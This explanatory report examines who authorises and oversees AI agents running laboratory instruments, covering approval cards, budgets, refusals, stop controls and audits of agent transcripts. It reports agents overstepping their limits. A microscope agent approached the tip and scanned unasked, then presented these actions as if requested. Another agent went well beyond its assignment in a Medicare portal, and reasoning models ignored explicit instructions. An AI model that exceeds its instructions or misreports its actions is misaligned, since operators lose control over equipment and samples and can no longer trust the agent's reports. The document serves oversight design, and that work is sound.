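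A script covers only the situations its authors considered. QuEra criticises its earlier script for this, but the new one is also a fixed script. It handles more disturbances because the agent had time to test hundreds of cases. When a task produces a surprise that nobody has tested, a person or a system has to decide what to do.

Some companies let the agent propose that decision and have other software check it. Automata (2026), which makes a platform for running automated laboratories, gives the example of labware left in the wrong slot. The platform detects the problem and calls Claude through MHS to diagnose it and prescribe a recovery, which the platform then assesses. The reliability of this check depends on the platform's rules. Misplaced labware is a fairly easy case, because the platform has a record of where it should be.

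In a separate post about its engineering work, QuEra compares an AI agent to a strong engineer who has just joined the team, and asks what should happen before the agent works on the code that controls a quantum computer. The comparison helps identify what the agent needs to know. It is less useful for accountability, because the company cannot hold an agent to account, as it could a new engineer, for ignoring what it was told.

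*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* proposes bounded delegation. The laboratory approves a defined procedure and a budget of materials in advance, and the agent has to ask before any meaningful departure from them. This is the most practical of the positions for overnight work, because the laser doesn't sit idle and people don't get a stream of requests that they may start to approve by reflex. It takes more preparation than the others, because someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a meaningful departure, and the three policies show that reasonable people could classify Carnegie Mellon's repeat in three different ways.

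### Where the accounts disagree

The published accounts of these trials conflict in several places. According to the account that accompanied Anthropic's announcement, four specialists had spent several months on QuEra's earlier recovery script, but QuEra's own report and press release both put the time at two to three weeks. The shorter figure is safer because QuEra is better placed to know how long its staff worked. It also makes the time saved by using an agent look smaller.

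The two versions of the tuning result also differ. According to noze, in Anthropic's version the agent reduced the laser's residual error from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, about tenfold, in 363 experiments. QuEra reports a fivefold cut in frequency noise after some 12,500 evaluations. These may be different measurements or different runs, since QuEra also describes an overnight run at a second wavelength that left the lock about ten times quieter.

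Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes software for automated biology, used MHS in a project to measure pollution in a Californian creek. During one run, a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagent. In Anthropic's version, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports Tetsuwan's version, in which the system sealed the plate and messaged a human operator, asking them to carry it to the centrifuge and later to carry it back. The two versions can both be true, but if the plate had gone missing, an investigator who had only Anthropic's would not have known that there was an operator to question.

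The last discrepancy is between Tetsuwan's and Anthropic's figures for the same test. Tetsuwan also used its system to improve predictions of how precisely a robot dispenses liquid, and measured 9,143 dispenses. About a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates rather than from the dispensing. After correcting for this and other problems, the company compared its predictions with the manufacturer's datasheet on 45 sessions set aside for testing. Its predictions were about 12% better overall. Tetsuwan reports that they were more accurate than the datasheet in 33 of the 45 sessions, with a p-value of about 0.003, while Anthropic reports 31 sessions and a p-value of about 0.001.

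A sign test can check which figures belong together. If the two methods were equally good, each session would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of winning at least w of 45 would be:

p = [C(45, w) + C(45, w+1) + … + C(45, 45)] / 2⁴⁵

Here C(45, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions out of 45. A one-sided test uses this value, and a two-sided test doubles it to include equally lopsided results in the datasheet's favour.

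| Sessions won | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 31 of 45 | 0.0080 | 0.016 |
| 33 of 45 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 |

Anthropic's 0.001 is close to the one-sided p-value for 33 wins, and Tetsuwan's 0.003 is close to the two-sided one. Neither fits 31 wins, so 31 is probably a mistake. Tetsuwan's predictions beat the datasheet whether they won 31 or 33 of the 45 sessions, but only a list of each session's winner could confirm which number is right.

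## A chemistry campaign with its permissions and refusals logged

Reports on the Model Hardware Standard trials rarely identify who set an agent's limits. A University of Toronto study by Liu and colleagues, dated 20 November 2026, is more useful because it reports what a person approved, which requests the software refused, and a limit that changed after the approval. The agent in the study chose measurements on a real instrument, under the checks already described for the Toronto laboratory.

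### The experiment

The campaign aimed to find which oxidant best turns p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into an azo dye. The plate had 28 wells: six oxidant systems at four strengths each, and four controls. People pipetted the reagents by hand, left the reactions on a shaker for 16 hours, filtered each well and loaded the plate into the instrument. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, then decided which well to inject next. For each injection, the instrument draws a sample from one well, normally 0.2 microlitres, and analyses it.

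The agent ranked potassium permanganate first, with the best yield at the highest strength. Liu and colleagues integrated the peaks separately and also found that it performed best, at about 30% of the theoretical yield. Several of the middle-ranked oxidants were too close to rank this way.

It is less clear who designed the plate. Liu and colleagues credit people with the design in their discussion of the study's limits, but their appendix describes the agent proposing the screen from the reagents in stock. Both accounts can be true, because the interface lets an agent fill in a plate layout that a person then corrects and confirms. Finding out why a particular reagent was on the plate would still require seeing the agent's draft and the corrections.

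### What the person approved

When the agent asks to start a campaign, a card appears in the conversation with buttons to approve or deny the request. The card shows the objective, the wells the agent may use, the measurement method and the injection budget (the maximum number of injections). Liu and colleagues call the approval "the single human sign-off". The software checks every later submission against the approved terms without asking anyone again.

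The agent drafts the card and words the objective based on the researcher's message. Anyone who approves the card without comparing the objective with that message may authorise the agent's misunderstanding of the request.

A separate switch turns on agent execution, and a person can turn it off at any time. Switching it off takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything. A Stop button cancels the agent's current turn. An emergency stop rejects all further submissions and prevents the campaign from waking the agent until someone releases the stop.

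The agent can reach the instrument only through the laboratory's software, and it cannot approve its own campaign, delete records or alter the history of its tool calls. When a measurement finishes, a program called the watcher wakes the agent to analyse the result and choose the next step.

### Twelve refusals

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, the online workspace it shared with the researchers. The software refused or deferred 12 of them, nine in the program that runs the agent and three in the device service on the instrument's computer.

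| Reason for refusal | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution was switched off | 1 | Agent program |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent program |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent program |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent program |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| The instrument's queue of 20 runs was full | 1 | Device service |

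The agent was refused on 12 of its 465 tool calls (2.6%), but this is not an error rate, because the total includes calls to read files and analyse data. Ten of the refusals came when it was submitting wells, in a campaign that made 20 injections, so it was refused fairly often when it tried to use the instrument.

In most of the refusals, the software stopped the agent from queuing a well twice or competing with another user, much as a booking system would. Only one request failed because a person had not yet given permission. The agent had tried to submit an injection while execution was off, and it then posted the request in the project room for the researcher to review. That was the right response, though Liu and colleagues had given the agent standing instructions to treat a refusal as information it could use to correct itself.

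No request was refused for using the wrong method, choosing a well outside the approved list or exceeding the budget. The agent stayed within all three limits, which is a good sign, but the campaign therefore did not test whether the software would enforce them. A test would need requests that break each limit on purpose, much as the Carnegie Mellon team deliberately introduced six equipment faults.

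The campaign's longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results, some of them presumably from wells already in the queue. All 12 refusals came within the first 52 minutes, so the software refused nothing for at least seven and a half hours of that stretch. The agent could therefore keep working without anyone answering questions, which QuEra's agent often could not. Someone may still have been watching through the interface, which shows the state of the campaign to anyone who opens it.

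### An ordinary injection

For a typical injection during the campaign, an institution could give good answers to the three questions. A person authorised it by approving the campaign and switching on execution, and she had delegated the choice of well to the agent. The limits were the approved wells, method, volume and budget. The record would contain the agent's request, the result and the agent's interpretation, each filed under the agent's identity and the name of the scientist who owned the room. An investigator could then distinguish the agent's actions from the scientist's.

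This is a better record than any of the published accounts of the MHS trials provide. It also makes the exceptions easier to find.

### The limit that changed after approval

The person approved a budget of 20 injections. About 20 minutes later, it was raised to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number was written directly to the campaign record without going through the approval step. Liu and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

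There was probably an innocent reason for the change. People had decided to extend the campaign to every well, and a budget of 30 would cover all 28 wells with two injections to spare. But the design was supposed to keep the software's limit the same as the one a person had approved. Both limits were 20 for the first 20 minutes. After that, the software would have allowed 30 injections, although a person had approved only 20.

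If the campaign had made a 25th injection, the software would have allowed it because its limit was 30, but the laboratory's approval covered only 20. The laboratory might also find a chat message in which a researcher asked for more, but that would not show that the person entitled to set the budget had agreed. The approver could honestly deny having authorised the injection, even though the software had worked correctly.

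An investigator who read only the approval would wrongly think that the agent had broken its limit and that the check had failed. Reading only the final campaign record would instead make them think, also wrongly, that the limit had been 30 from the start. This second mistake is harder to notice because nothing looks out of place.

Fortunately, the campaign used exactly 20 injections, which was within the original budget, so none of them depended on the change. Extra injections would have done little harm anyway, since each one uses a tiny part of a sample and the replays allowed about 15 minutes for it. Ten extra injections would be more serious if they used the last of a patient's tissue.

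The change also weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the agent may not change the campaign's limits. There is no evidence that the agent did so, but the record could be changed without an approval, so the protection depends on who or what can write to the record as well as on the approval card. A laboratory that adopts this design should find out which people and programs have that access, and confirm that the agent's tools do not.

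### What an amendment should record

A campaign in the Toronto system starts as a draft, then becomes approved, executing, and either completed or abandoned. There is no stage for revising an approved plan. The researchers also couldn't have added a second plan with a larger budget, because the software refuses a second set of limits on the same experiment. It did so twice when the agent tried to start a campaign that already existed. They could perhaps have abandoned the campaign and started again, but few people would do that to change one number.

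The simplest remedy would be to show the approval card again with the proposed change marked on it. The amendment would need to record:

- the old limit and the new one, with the old one still readable;
- who asked for the change, who approved it and why;
- when the new limit took effect, and how many injections the campaign had already used;
- whether any injections made outside the campaign count towards it.

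Most of this is ordinary practice in regulated work. The eCFR, for example, requires protocol changes in chemical safety studies to be signed. But an agent may act on a new limit within seconds, so a signature the next morning would be too late. The software should keep enforcing the old limit until someone has approved a higher one. A reduction could take effect at once and be explained later, because delaying it could ruin a sample.

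If this step had existed, the researcher could have raised the budget in less than a minute. People will work around a control that doesn't allow for ordinary changes, usually for good reasons.

### Eleven injections before approval

The instrument also made 11 injections and ran one blank before anyone approved the campaign. Approval is required only for submissions within a campaign, although Liu and colleagues describe the interface as allowing no submissions until a person clicks Approve. A person can submit a single injection through a form, and so can the agent once execution is switched on.

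The campaign's approval therefore does not cover these injections. If a researcher submitted one, the researcher authorised it. If the agent did, its authority came from whoever had turned on the switch. That person had consented to much less specific terms, because the switch only permits the agent to register plates and submit single runs, whereas the card specifies an objective, a list of wells and a budget.

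The usual checks on the sample, the method and the instrument still applied. But the campaign had no budget yet, so injections could continue until the queue ran out or whoever was watching stopped them.

These earlier injections must have supplied some of the measurements, because the campaign's 20 injections could not have covered 28 wells alone. The campaign stayed within its own budget, but the combined total of 31 injections is more than either budget allowed. The count of 20 is right if the budget was meant to control the agent's work during the campaign. If it was meant to protect the samples or ration the instrument, the earlier injections should have counted too.

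A laboratory could close this gap by giving the switch its own limit, perhaps five trial injections, and carrying the total over when a campaign begins. Banning trial runs would be a mistake because they are useful, but they need their own approval.

### Events outside the agent's log

The log of tool calls gives a good account of the agent's work, but not of the rest of the campaign. Wells B2 and C4 ended the campaign without usable data, and Liu and colleagues mark both as failed transfers because neither gave a signal from a reference compound that people had added to every well. The missing signal is enough to reject the measurements, but it does not show what went wrong when someone filtered those two samples by hand, because the study had no single log covering preparation, instrument use, the agent's choices and people's interventions.

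After the last campaign injection, the researcher asked the agent to queue wells B2 and C4 again. The agent resubmitted B2, but the device service refused because somebody was operating the instrument directly through the manufacturer's software. The log shows no further injection of C4. The table of 12 refusals omits the B2 refusal because the team had already exported the table's data, so there were at least 13 refusals in total.

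People could also use the instrument through the manufacturer's software. The device service could detect that the instrument was busy, which prevented a collision, but the agent's log did not show what the other user was doing. Two earlier refusals also happened because another session was using the instrument. Anyone reconstructing a full day on that instrument would need to combine the records of several users.

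Hand preparation creates another risk because the software identifies each sample by its position on the plate. If somebody loads a plate the wrong way round, every later record will look in order but be wrong. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, from an overlapping team, that requires an authenticated technician to certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry begins. A named person therefore vouches for the physical step that the software has to rely on.

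### How the budget changed the search

The physical campaign measured every well, so it could not show how a limit affects an agent that has to choose which wells to measure. Liu and colleagues tested this by replaying the data. The same agent used a simulated instrument, which returned a well's stored measurement only when the agent selected that well. They ran 23 campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections, usually three at each budget but only one each at 20 and 28.

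With tight injection budgets, the agent picked wells it expected to be informative and typically reached the best one at about its seventh injection. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st. Testing the plate row by row would have reached that well at the 20th injection, so the agent was hardly searching.

The agent's instructions in the replays were to "minimize injections" and not to measure wells whose outcome it could already establish. In the run with the largest budget, it covered the plate anyway. Liu and colleagues caution that a single run needs repeating, and the agent might have searched differently a second time. But the result is plausible because the agent can read its remaining budget when it chooses a well, so a number entered as a maximum can also serve as a hint about how much work to do.

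The person who sets a resource limit therefore has more influence over the method than she may realise. A generous budget does harm if it leads the agent to use two-thirds of the samples before it reaches the useful one. Liu and colleagues recommend that an expert choose the budget deliberately and that the objective make clear whether speed or full coverage matters more.

It is also another reason to record when a limit changes. If a budget rises from 20 to 30 during a search, the agent may start choosing wells differently, even if it never uses the extra ten. A reader who did not know about the change could mistake the new pattern for a response to the chemistry.

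### Stopping the agent and checking the chemistry

This evidence comes from one instrument, one model and one plate. A different model might attempt actions outside its limits more often. An experiment in which the agent decided when to take a sample, rather than which sample to measure, could produce other kinds of refusal.

Nobody used the emergency stop or the Stop button during the campaign, so there is no evidence that either works. By design, neither interrupts an injection already under way. This is reasonable for a seven-minute chromatography run that uses a few millilitres of solvent, but an overheating reaction would have to be stopped before the current step finished. Liu and colleagues also did not test a campaign that pauses when a prespecified problem occurs and waits for a person to decide whether to continue. A laboratory could test the stop controls and this kind of pause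 cheaply on a plate of solvent before relying on them.

The campaign had no hazard limit either. The checks control which requests reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is dangerous. Here, the reactions had finished before the agent began to submit wells, and people had mixed every reagent, so they had a chance to notice a dangerous combination in the screen the agent proposed. Liu and colleagues now want the agent to choose the next reaction as well, with a person or a machine preparing it, and they suggest adding a hazard assessment before anyone approves the limits. If a machine did the mixing, a person's last check beforehand might be the approval card, which currently has no entry for hazards.

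## Do agents keep to instructions, and do people review what they approve?

The Toronto campaign assumed, without testing, that an agent will keep to the limits it receives and that the person who clicked Approve made a real decision. None of the software's 12 refusals involved an attempt to exceed the approved terms, but one campaign is weak evidence that agents generally keep to their limits. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though mostly with older models or in settings other than laboratories.

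### An agent that carried on

The most direct evidence on whether agents keep to instructions comes from a test using an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, connected four language models to a real microscope and set them 100 tasks. Fifty-six were basic, such as withdrawing the tip or setting the image width to 150 nanometres. The others were harder, such as capturing an image and calculating the height of its tallest feature. Each model tried every task three times, for a total of 300 attempts per model.

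GPT-4o did best but failed in 29% of its attempts. Most failures came from faulty code. In 5.7% of attempts, or about 17 of the 300, the agent failed because it did not follow the instruction. The team's earlier preprint gives 15% for this category, but its failure categories add up to more than 29%.

The supplement to that preprint, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), includes a log of a case in which the user asked the agent only to change the cantilever (the small flexible arm that carries the tip) in the microscope's software. The agent made the change, then looked up the code for moving the tip towards the sample, ran it, and started a scan. Its final message listed all three actions as though the user had requested them. Mandal and colleagues describe such tip movements as potentially risky and saw other models exceed their instructions too.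 They call the behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that agents may act from memory instead of following instructions.

The agent's standing instructions may also explain the mistake. They listed the steps for capturing an image: set the parameters, approach the tip "if directed to do so", and scan. After changing a setting, the agent may have continued down the list and ignored the condition. If so, a better prompt might have prevented this mistake, but the incident would still be a reason not to rely on limits that exist only in a prompt.

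The 5.7% is a rough guide to how often these agents overstepped. The team marked any extra step as an error, even a harmless one, which raises the figure. But it put each failed attempt in only one category, so the figure may leave out attempts that overstepped and also had faulty code. If the rate applied independently to each of 20 tasks in a night, the chance of an agent overstepping at least once would be 69%.

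To protect the microscope, Mandal and colleagues withheld documentation for operations that could seriously damage it, such as laser alignment, and left those to trained people. However, they counted moving the tip as a general operation, so the agent had the documentation it needed for the unrequested approach. To stop it, software would have had to compare each command with the user's task. The team considered having a person review risky actions but decided against it because experiments would have to wait for people.

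All four models date from 2024. Laboratories now use much more capable ones, but it would be unwise to assume that these reliably keep to instructions. Newer tests tend to measure something else. *Labference* (2026), for example, tests whether a robot's next action fits the result of its last one. In a weighing task, a GPT-driven system chose the correct weight in all ten trials and completed eight, but the task did not measure whether it would respect a limit. Claude Opus 5 stayed within its terms in Toronto, while the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 went well beyond its assignment.

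### Better arithmetic, worse obedience

A more capable model may even follow some instructions less closely. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLabs*, describe a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a chemist's request into a procedure for a liquid-handling robot. They tested 20 configurations, ten times each, on five experiments that ranged in difficulty from a set of eight calibration samples to a series of timed reactions with vials moving between two plates.

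The team compared every procedure with one written by an expert. To score the steps, it used a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the agent's steps that appear in the expert's procedure, and R is the share of the expert's steps that the agent included. A perfect match scores 1, and the best configuration averaged about 0.87. The lowest typical error in the amounts of each chemical was about 3% of the range in the expert's procedure.

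The choice of model affected the accuracy of the amounts most. Some configurations used GPT-4o, and others used o3-mini, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. In systems with several agents, reasoning models reduced errors in the amounts by 83%. In one experiment, the non-reasoning models treated a 1% solution of an ingredient as the pure chemical, which would deliver about a hundredth of the intended amount.

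But the reasoning models also tended to split the addition of water into several steps, despite explicit instructions against this in both the main prompt and the self-checks. When every agent used o3-mini, only 74% of the chemical additions matched the expert's, compared with 87% when a single agent used it. The fault was minor, because the extra steps made the procedures less efficient but didn't make the chemistry wrong. Panapitiya and colleagues are still right to find the pattern concerning, because a laboratory cannot conclude from an improvement in an agent's calculations that the agent will also keep to its limits.

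### What the self-checks missed

AutoLabs has a language model review each procedure before it goes to the robot. In a guided check, the model looks for known mistakes one at a time, such as the wrong set of vials. In an unguided check, it looks for any mistake and can revise the procedure up to five times. According to R&D World, guided checks corrected the steps better, while unguided checks caught more errors in the amounts but sometimes added unnecessary water.

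Neither kind removed all the recurring errors, which included:

- miscalculated volumes for diluted solutions;
- missing instructions to heat, stir or cap the vials;
- inconsistent units;
- unnecessary additions of solvent.

This is not surprising, because a model that misreads a 1% solution when writing the procedure may misread it again when checking. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that prompt instructions cannot guarantee compliance. Ordinary code translates the finished steps into the robot's format, and a person has to check them before the robot runs.

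People also missed errors. R&D World reports that an expert engineer greatly improved the procedures but overlooked missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate, and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, its procedures were less accurate than when it received a standard reply telling it to use its best judgement. This was a case study of one instrument, and the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments, but it shows that adding a person can make the result worse, especially if the questions are beyond that person's knowledge.

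### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

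Incorrect AI suggestions can also mislead professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

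The tendency to accept an AI's suggestions probably carries over to laboratories, but these percentages do not, because the tasks, the time available and the share of wrong suggestions all differ. The quality team at a packaging site behaved in much the same way when it approved every one of an AI tool's risk ratings. Someone who approves an agent's request may be in a worse position than the radiologists, because they could see the mammogram, while an approver may have only the agent's summary.

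In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors from automation bias if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Naming an approver may therefore improve the decision as well as identify who made it. For this to work in a laboratory, approvers must know beforehand that they may have to explain their decisions, and they need enough information to check each request.

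### Ninety-three approvals in a hundred

People who can judge a single request well may judge badly when they have to review dozens. The best figures on this come from software development. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure while introducing a feature that lets software make many of the decisions instead, so it had a reason to stress how rarely people refuse.

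A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user rejects 70, an approval rate of 93%. Those 70 could include all of the harmful requests or none of them. A laboratory could test how carefully its staff review requests by planting a few that it knows to be wrong, using a plate of solvent in place of real samples, and counting how many the staff catch.

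Another Anthropic report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them have probably moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

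That is a sensible way to write software, because a programmer can usually undo a bad change. It suits a laboratory less well, because nobody can undo the use of a sample and there may be nobody watching at 3 a.m. Laboratory agents act more slowly, though, so an approver may face fewer requests an hour and give each one more thought. That effect on approvers is a guess, as there seem to be no comparable published approval rates for laboratories.

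### Approving the plan and referring departures

The alternative is bounded delegation. A person approves a procedure and a budget beforehand, and the software holds only requests that differ significantly from what was approved. The person makes one careful decision at the start instead of facing the constant questions that left QuEra's experiments idle overnight.

The software needs a definition of "significantly different" that it can apply. A laboratory could require a person's decision whenever:

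- the agent wants to use a substance, operation or instrument that the plan does not include;
- a setting falls outside its approved range;
- the request would exceed the budget or use the last of a sample;
- a control sample gives an unexpected result.

With this in place, the software would have held the microscope agent's request to approach the tip, because the approved task was to change the cantilever.

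It would not have caught most of AutoLabs's mistakes. A plan that omits stirring the vials breaks no limit, and an amount a hundred times too small may still be within the approved range. The agent would be correctly following a plan that was wrong. When a plan is approved beforehand, an error in that single decision can therefore affect every sample. The laboratory should give the decision to someone who understands both the chemistry and the robot, and have ordinary code recalculate the amounts. The approver should also see the original request beside the agent's plan, because automation bias affects the review of plans too.

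### Letting autonomy follow evidence

A laboratory that starts with tight limits needs some basis for loosening them. PegasusAI Studio, which helps scientists build and run computing workflows on shared machines, has an explicit rule for this, "Autonomy must follow evidence" (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*).

The system has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and suggests changes. At "approve", the default, it can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but it needs permission to change other files. It must also ask before it submits any workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. At "autopilot", it would act without asking.

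The restriction on other files makes sense because some of them control the agent's own permissions. An agent that could edit them freely might remove the need to ask for permission. A laboratory should protect its approved budgets and equipment limits in the same way.

Thareja and colleagues have not moved any kind of action to autopilot, where the agent would act without approval, but one candidate is resubmitting a workflow after a repair. In one case, two runs failed because software packages were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the packages and resubmitted the workflow, which succeeded less than an hour after the first failure. To help judge whether such repairs need approval, the system records what happens after each failure and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. When the paper appeared, the system had collected no feedback for evaluation, and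 its users were mainly its developers and their collaborators.

The rule has therefore limited autonomy without yet justifying any. That is reasonable for a new system, but a laboratory would need stricter evidence, because a failed experiment may use up its sample, whereas a failed computing job can be rerun. The laboratory should also count how often the agent oversteps, because a user could truthfully report that a repair worked even if the agent also did something without permission.

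### When to ask a person

A simple rule can help a laboratory to decide which requests to refer to a person:

ask if p × L > c

p is the probability that the agent's proposed step is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the loss from asking. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Routine reading | Unique sample |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Loss from an error (L) | $5 | $20,000 |
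| Expected loss (p × L) | $0.10 | $400 |
| Cost of asking (c) | $10 | $10 |
| **Decision** | **Don't ask** | **Ask** |

The agent is equally reliable in both cases, but the answer differs because the cost of an error differs. With these numbers, it would never be worth asking about the routine reading, since even an error that was certain to happen would cost only $5. This assumes that somebody notices the error and repeats the reading. If a false reading could pass unnoticed into a published result, the loss would be much larger.

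For the unique sample, asking is worthwhile unless the probability of error is below $10 / $20,000, or 0.05%. If an agent completes n independent attempts without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would therefore take about 6,000 attempts without an error. A laboratory will never have that much evidence for most unique samples, so it should keep asking.

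The rule also assumes that the person will catch the error. If she catches it only with probability q, asking is worthwhile when:

q × p × L > c

Suppose the only person available is a student asleep at home, who would catch one error in five, and waking him costs $100. The expected benefit is 0.2 × $400 = $80, so it isn't worth waking him. Rather than let the agent go ahead, the software can hold the sample until morning, if the sample will keep, and let someone better placed decide.

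Some of these inputs are matters of fact, such as the price of a plate or an hour's wages. A laboratory can also estimate p from past runs and q from planted errors, although someone still has to judge whether the past runs are a fair guide to a new experiment. But no test can establish what the last piece of a patient's tissue is worth, or how much a scientist's sleep or a week's delay should count. If someone values the tissue at $400 instead of $20,000, the expected loss falls to $8 and the agent no longer has to ask.

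Whoever chooses that number is deciding what to delegate, so the laboratory should record their name and reasons along with the limit. Multiplying probability by loss is also a choice, because it treats a 2% chance of losing $20,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $400. A laboratory with hundreds of similar samples might accept that, but one with a single sample from a patient who has died could reasonably insist that a person decide every time.

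## Can the record show what happened?

A laboratory's record of who set each limit and why is useful only if someone who was not there can later work out what happened from it. Accounts of the Model Hardware Standard trials conflict in several places, and an outsider cannot resolve the conflicts without the underlying logs. Several research teams have tried to reconstruct events from such records, mostly by having AI models read them, and some have measured how often the reconstructions were right.

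### Fifty hours at a synchrotron

The most detailed attempt is *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AI agents to run experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, on a synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays. One scientist gave directions. A lead agent passed the work to other agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. In three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours, the team mapped how tiny particles pack together in thin films.

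The system kept every message that the scientist and the agents exchanged, 4,794 in total, along with the changes the agents made to code with their editing tools. Afterwards, a Claude model audited these transcripts in several stages:

- It labelled the purpose of each message without seeing who had sent it.
- Two separate readings listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in the messages. If only one reading found an item, two of three further checks had to confirm it.
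- The model then linked the items into chains. A decision might lead back to somebody's idea and forward to a change in the code and a result. A correction led to whoever introduced the error, whoever caught it and whoever fixed it. Each link also needed two votes out of three.

The lead agent made 53–58% of the decisions, depending on the session, and the scientist made 31–38%. This count gives a trivial decision the same weight as a change of scientific objective, and it includes decisions participants made about their own ideas. When one participant decided on another's idea, the scientist made the decision 51–55% of the time and the lead agent 35–44%. The percentages alone could support the view that either was in control, so an institution that wants to know who was should ask which decisions each of them made.

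The audit found 392 corrections. In 59–68% of them, two or more participants helped introduce, catch or fix the error. The lead agent introduced the most errors (45–61%), but the scientist made some too, once giving the wrong data folder and once a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. The agents caught both. Shared involvement can make it hard to assign responsibility, which is a small-scale version of the problem of many hands, but the transcripts usually make it possible to tell who did what.

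The record does not always show what happened. For 36 of the 392 corrections, the audit found no message that had introduced the error. For 206 of the 1,633 decisions, about one in eight, it found no link to any earlier idea or evidence. Some of those decisions may have needed no explanation, but an investigator who had to explain one would have little evidence to work from.

### A setting that did not take effect

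During the third session, the software's minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw in a plot of the results that the measurements were still falling on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose positions then found and corrected the fault in its code.

The lead agent correctly confirmed that the setting was 0.01 mm, but an investigator who relied on that message would still have been wrong about how the instrument was moving. The mistake probably had little effect here, because the X-ray beam was 0.1 to 0.2 mm wide. It would have been far more serious if the code had ignored a maximum laser power instead.

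The system had also logged the position of each measurement, so it had evidence of the fault from the start, but nobody had compared the positions with the setting. Ordinary code could make that comparison after the first few measurements. A laboratory should make the same kind of comparison for any limit that matters, because a record of the limit that applied is weak evidence that anything enforced it.

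Luthra and colleagues found that the scientist often caught errors like this by looking at the outputs, while the agents more often diagnosed problems from code and logs. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of packing and that the software had fitted orientations to images with no valid peaks. In both cases, a log of the commands would have looked normal.

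The agents' memories were no substitute for the transcripts either. In the second session the lead agent had a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the system summarised its conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The other agents then had to correct many of its statements about their own programs. Luthra and colleagues think the repeated summarising may have been the reason. A laboratory that asks an agent what it did may therefore get an answer based on repeated summaries instead of the full conversation.

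### How far to trust the audit

Claude models ran the experiments and another Claude model audited them, so the team asked people and two OpenAI models to check samples of the auditor's work. A chain passed only if every link was right, including who deserved credit or blame for each step.

| Checker | Correction chains confirmed | Decision chains confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 18 of 21 (86%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
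| GPT-5.6 Sol | 330 of 392 (84%) | 390 of 450 (87%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 310 of 392 (79%) | 377 of 450 (84%) |

The models confirmed 83–94% of the chains in two smaller sets about important changes to the experiments, and the human confirmed 67–83%. The overall findings held up under these checks. Corrections involving several participants still made up 58–70% of the total when the team counted only chains that both OpenAI models confirmed.

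The human figures are based on too few cases to be very reassuring. With 8 of 13 chains confirmed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 86% (95% confidence interval). The two human raters were also probably not independent of the project, since their initials match those of two of the paper's authors.

People also disagreed with each other about what the messages meant. The two human raters gave the same label to 57% of 60 sampled messages, which deliberately included some hard cases. Since some of that agreement would happen by chance, the team used Cohen's kappa to correct for it:

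κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, about 19% in this case, so κ = (0.57 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people who know the experiment cannot agree more often than this on whether a message is an idea or a decision, better software will not remove the ambiguity. A laboratory could remove some of it by having people label important approvals as approvals when they give them.

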